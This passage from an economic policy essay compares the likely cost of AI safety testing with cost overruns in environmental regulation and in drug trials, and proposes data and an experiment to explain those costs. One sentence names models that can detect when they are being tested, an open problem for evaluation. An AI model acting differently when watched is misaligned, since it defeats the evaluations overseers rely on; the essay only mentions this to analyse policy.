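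Costs can also turn out far higher than forecast. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports 34 comparisons of forecasts and outcomes, with only a slight tendency to overestimate costs. One exception was a rule requiring fuel suppliers to use more biofuel. In 2013 and 2014, the price of the credits that suppliers used to comply rose to as much as 15 times the EPA's cost estimate. Speculation probably accounted for some of the peak, but average prices were also well above the forecast. The EPA had counted on advanced biofuels that the industry was slow to develop.

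That case is a warning about any AI rule that relies on a method nobody has yet perfected, such as a reliable test for models that can detect when they are being tested. Harrington and colleagues noted in 1999 that public works and other first-of-a-kind projects are famous for going over budget, and asked why innovation doesn't produce unexpected savings there too. A weapons filter that many companies can copy resembles a pollution control that engineers install in one factory after another, but keeping a new and more capable model under control looks more like a first-of-a-kind project.

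### Why long experience hasn't made drug trials cheap

Drug companies have been testing their products on people for generations, and testing still accounts for most of the cost of developing a drug. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated costs from trial contracts, patient numbers and success rates between 2000 and 2018. Developing one approved drug cost an average of $172.7 million in cash. Clinical trials before approval accounted for $117.4 million of that, or 68%.

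| What the estimate includes | Cost per approved drug in $ million | Share spent on clinical trials before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cash spent on the approved drug | 172.7 | 68% |
| Also drugs that failed | 515.8 | 60.5% |
| Also the cost of tying up money for years | 879.3 | 53% |

Trials after approval took another 23.7% of the cash cost. The government's review took only 1.5%, so the expense is in producing the evidence, not submitting it. The same trials also show whether a drug works, so these shares are not purely a safety cost.

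The physician's essay estimates that drug companies spend 50% to 90% of development costs on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a few per cent. Both ranges are the physician's own rough estimates, and the AI figure relies partly on unnamed insiders. The AI figure is at least consistent with the testing campaign estimated earlier, which would add 0.6% to a $1 billion training budget.

Practice hasn't brought the drug industry's costs down. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports that the industry spent $83 billion on research and development in 2019, about ten times as much per year as in the 1980s after inflation. Part of the increase paid for more new drugs. But the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold decline where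 a learning curve would show a rise. *When Quality Beats Quantity* tries to explain this trend, which earlier researchers had named "Eroom's Law."

These figures cover all drug research, so they don't prove that an identical trial became more expensive. Part of the explanation is that a new drug has to compete with a growing number of good ones already on sale. Another part is inherent in trials, because researchers have to wait for a disease to progress or a side effect to appear. The final stage before approval typically enrols about 630 patients in each trial and lasts 38 months.

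Most AI tests don't have to wait for a human body to respond, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which a drug company can't do with a patient. The record of drug testing is therefore a poor guide to the time and money that automated tests take. It is a better guide to uplift studies, which need human participants, and to harms that appear only after months of ordinary use.

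Drug companies save time when they can reuse earlier work. The Congressional Budget Office notes that seasonal flu vaccines take much less time to develop and approve than most vaccines because manufacturers and regulators have used the same technologies and procedures before. Anthropic similarly reused Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. Developers can expect to save time this way on modest updates, but not on a model with a new kind of dangerous ability.

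Developers can also finish sooner without making the work cheaper. During the Covid-19 pandemic, vaccine companies combined early trial stages and built factories before the trials had finished. Three vaccines had emergency authorisation in the United States a year after doctors diagnosed the country's first case. The government committed more than $19 billion to the effort, partly to cover the risk of preparing to make vaccines that might fail. An AI developer also risks wasting money to save time, on a smaller scale, when it builds safeguards before it knows whether a model will need them.

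### Data that would separate the explanations

Developers already hold most of the information needed to choose between the three explanations. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning a later study of a rule's cost at the time regulators adopt it, because the necessary data are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Regulators in California, New York or Illinois could ask for the following records, and could keep them confidential if companies feared for their trade secrets:

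- **Cost of repeated work.** Staff hours, fees and computing for the same test or safeguard on successive models, with the required level of protection held constant. A steady fall would favour inexperience, and a flat line would favour inherent cost.
- **New work and old work.** The share of each model's safety budget that goes on measures the company has never used before, with the date when it retires each old one. If the price of old measures falls while spending on new ones grows faster, the target is moving.
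- **Reasons for waiting.** The number of days lost to arranging access, finding specialists, repairing faulty tests, running the experiments and fixing the model. Better organisation can shorten the first three, but may do little for an experiment that has to last six weeks.
- **Forecasts.** What the safety team expected each measure to cost and how long it expected the work to take, written down before the work began. Without that record, a team may remember a difficult job as one it always knew would be difficult.

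An experiment could separate the effect of experience from that of other differences between companies. Several developers, some experienced and some new to safety testing, would run the same dangerous-capability evaluation on the same open-weight model. Independent testers would check that each result met the same standard, and each company would report its hours and costs. Half the newcomers would receive the experienced teams' written procedures, and half would start from scratch. If the newcomers with the procedures matched the experienced teams' costs, publishing methods would remove most of the burden of inexperience. If they still took much longer, they would be missing a skill that people have to learn by doing the work. If all the groups spent about the same, practice would not explain the cost of this kind of test.
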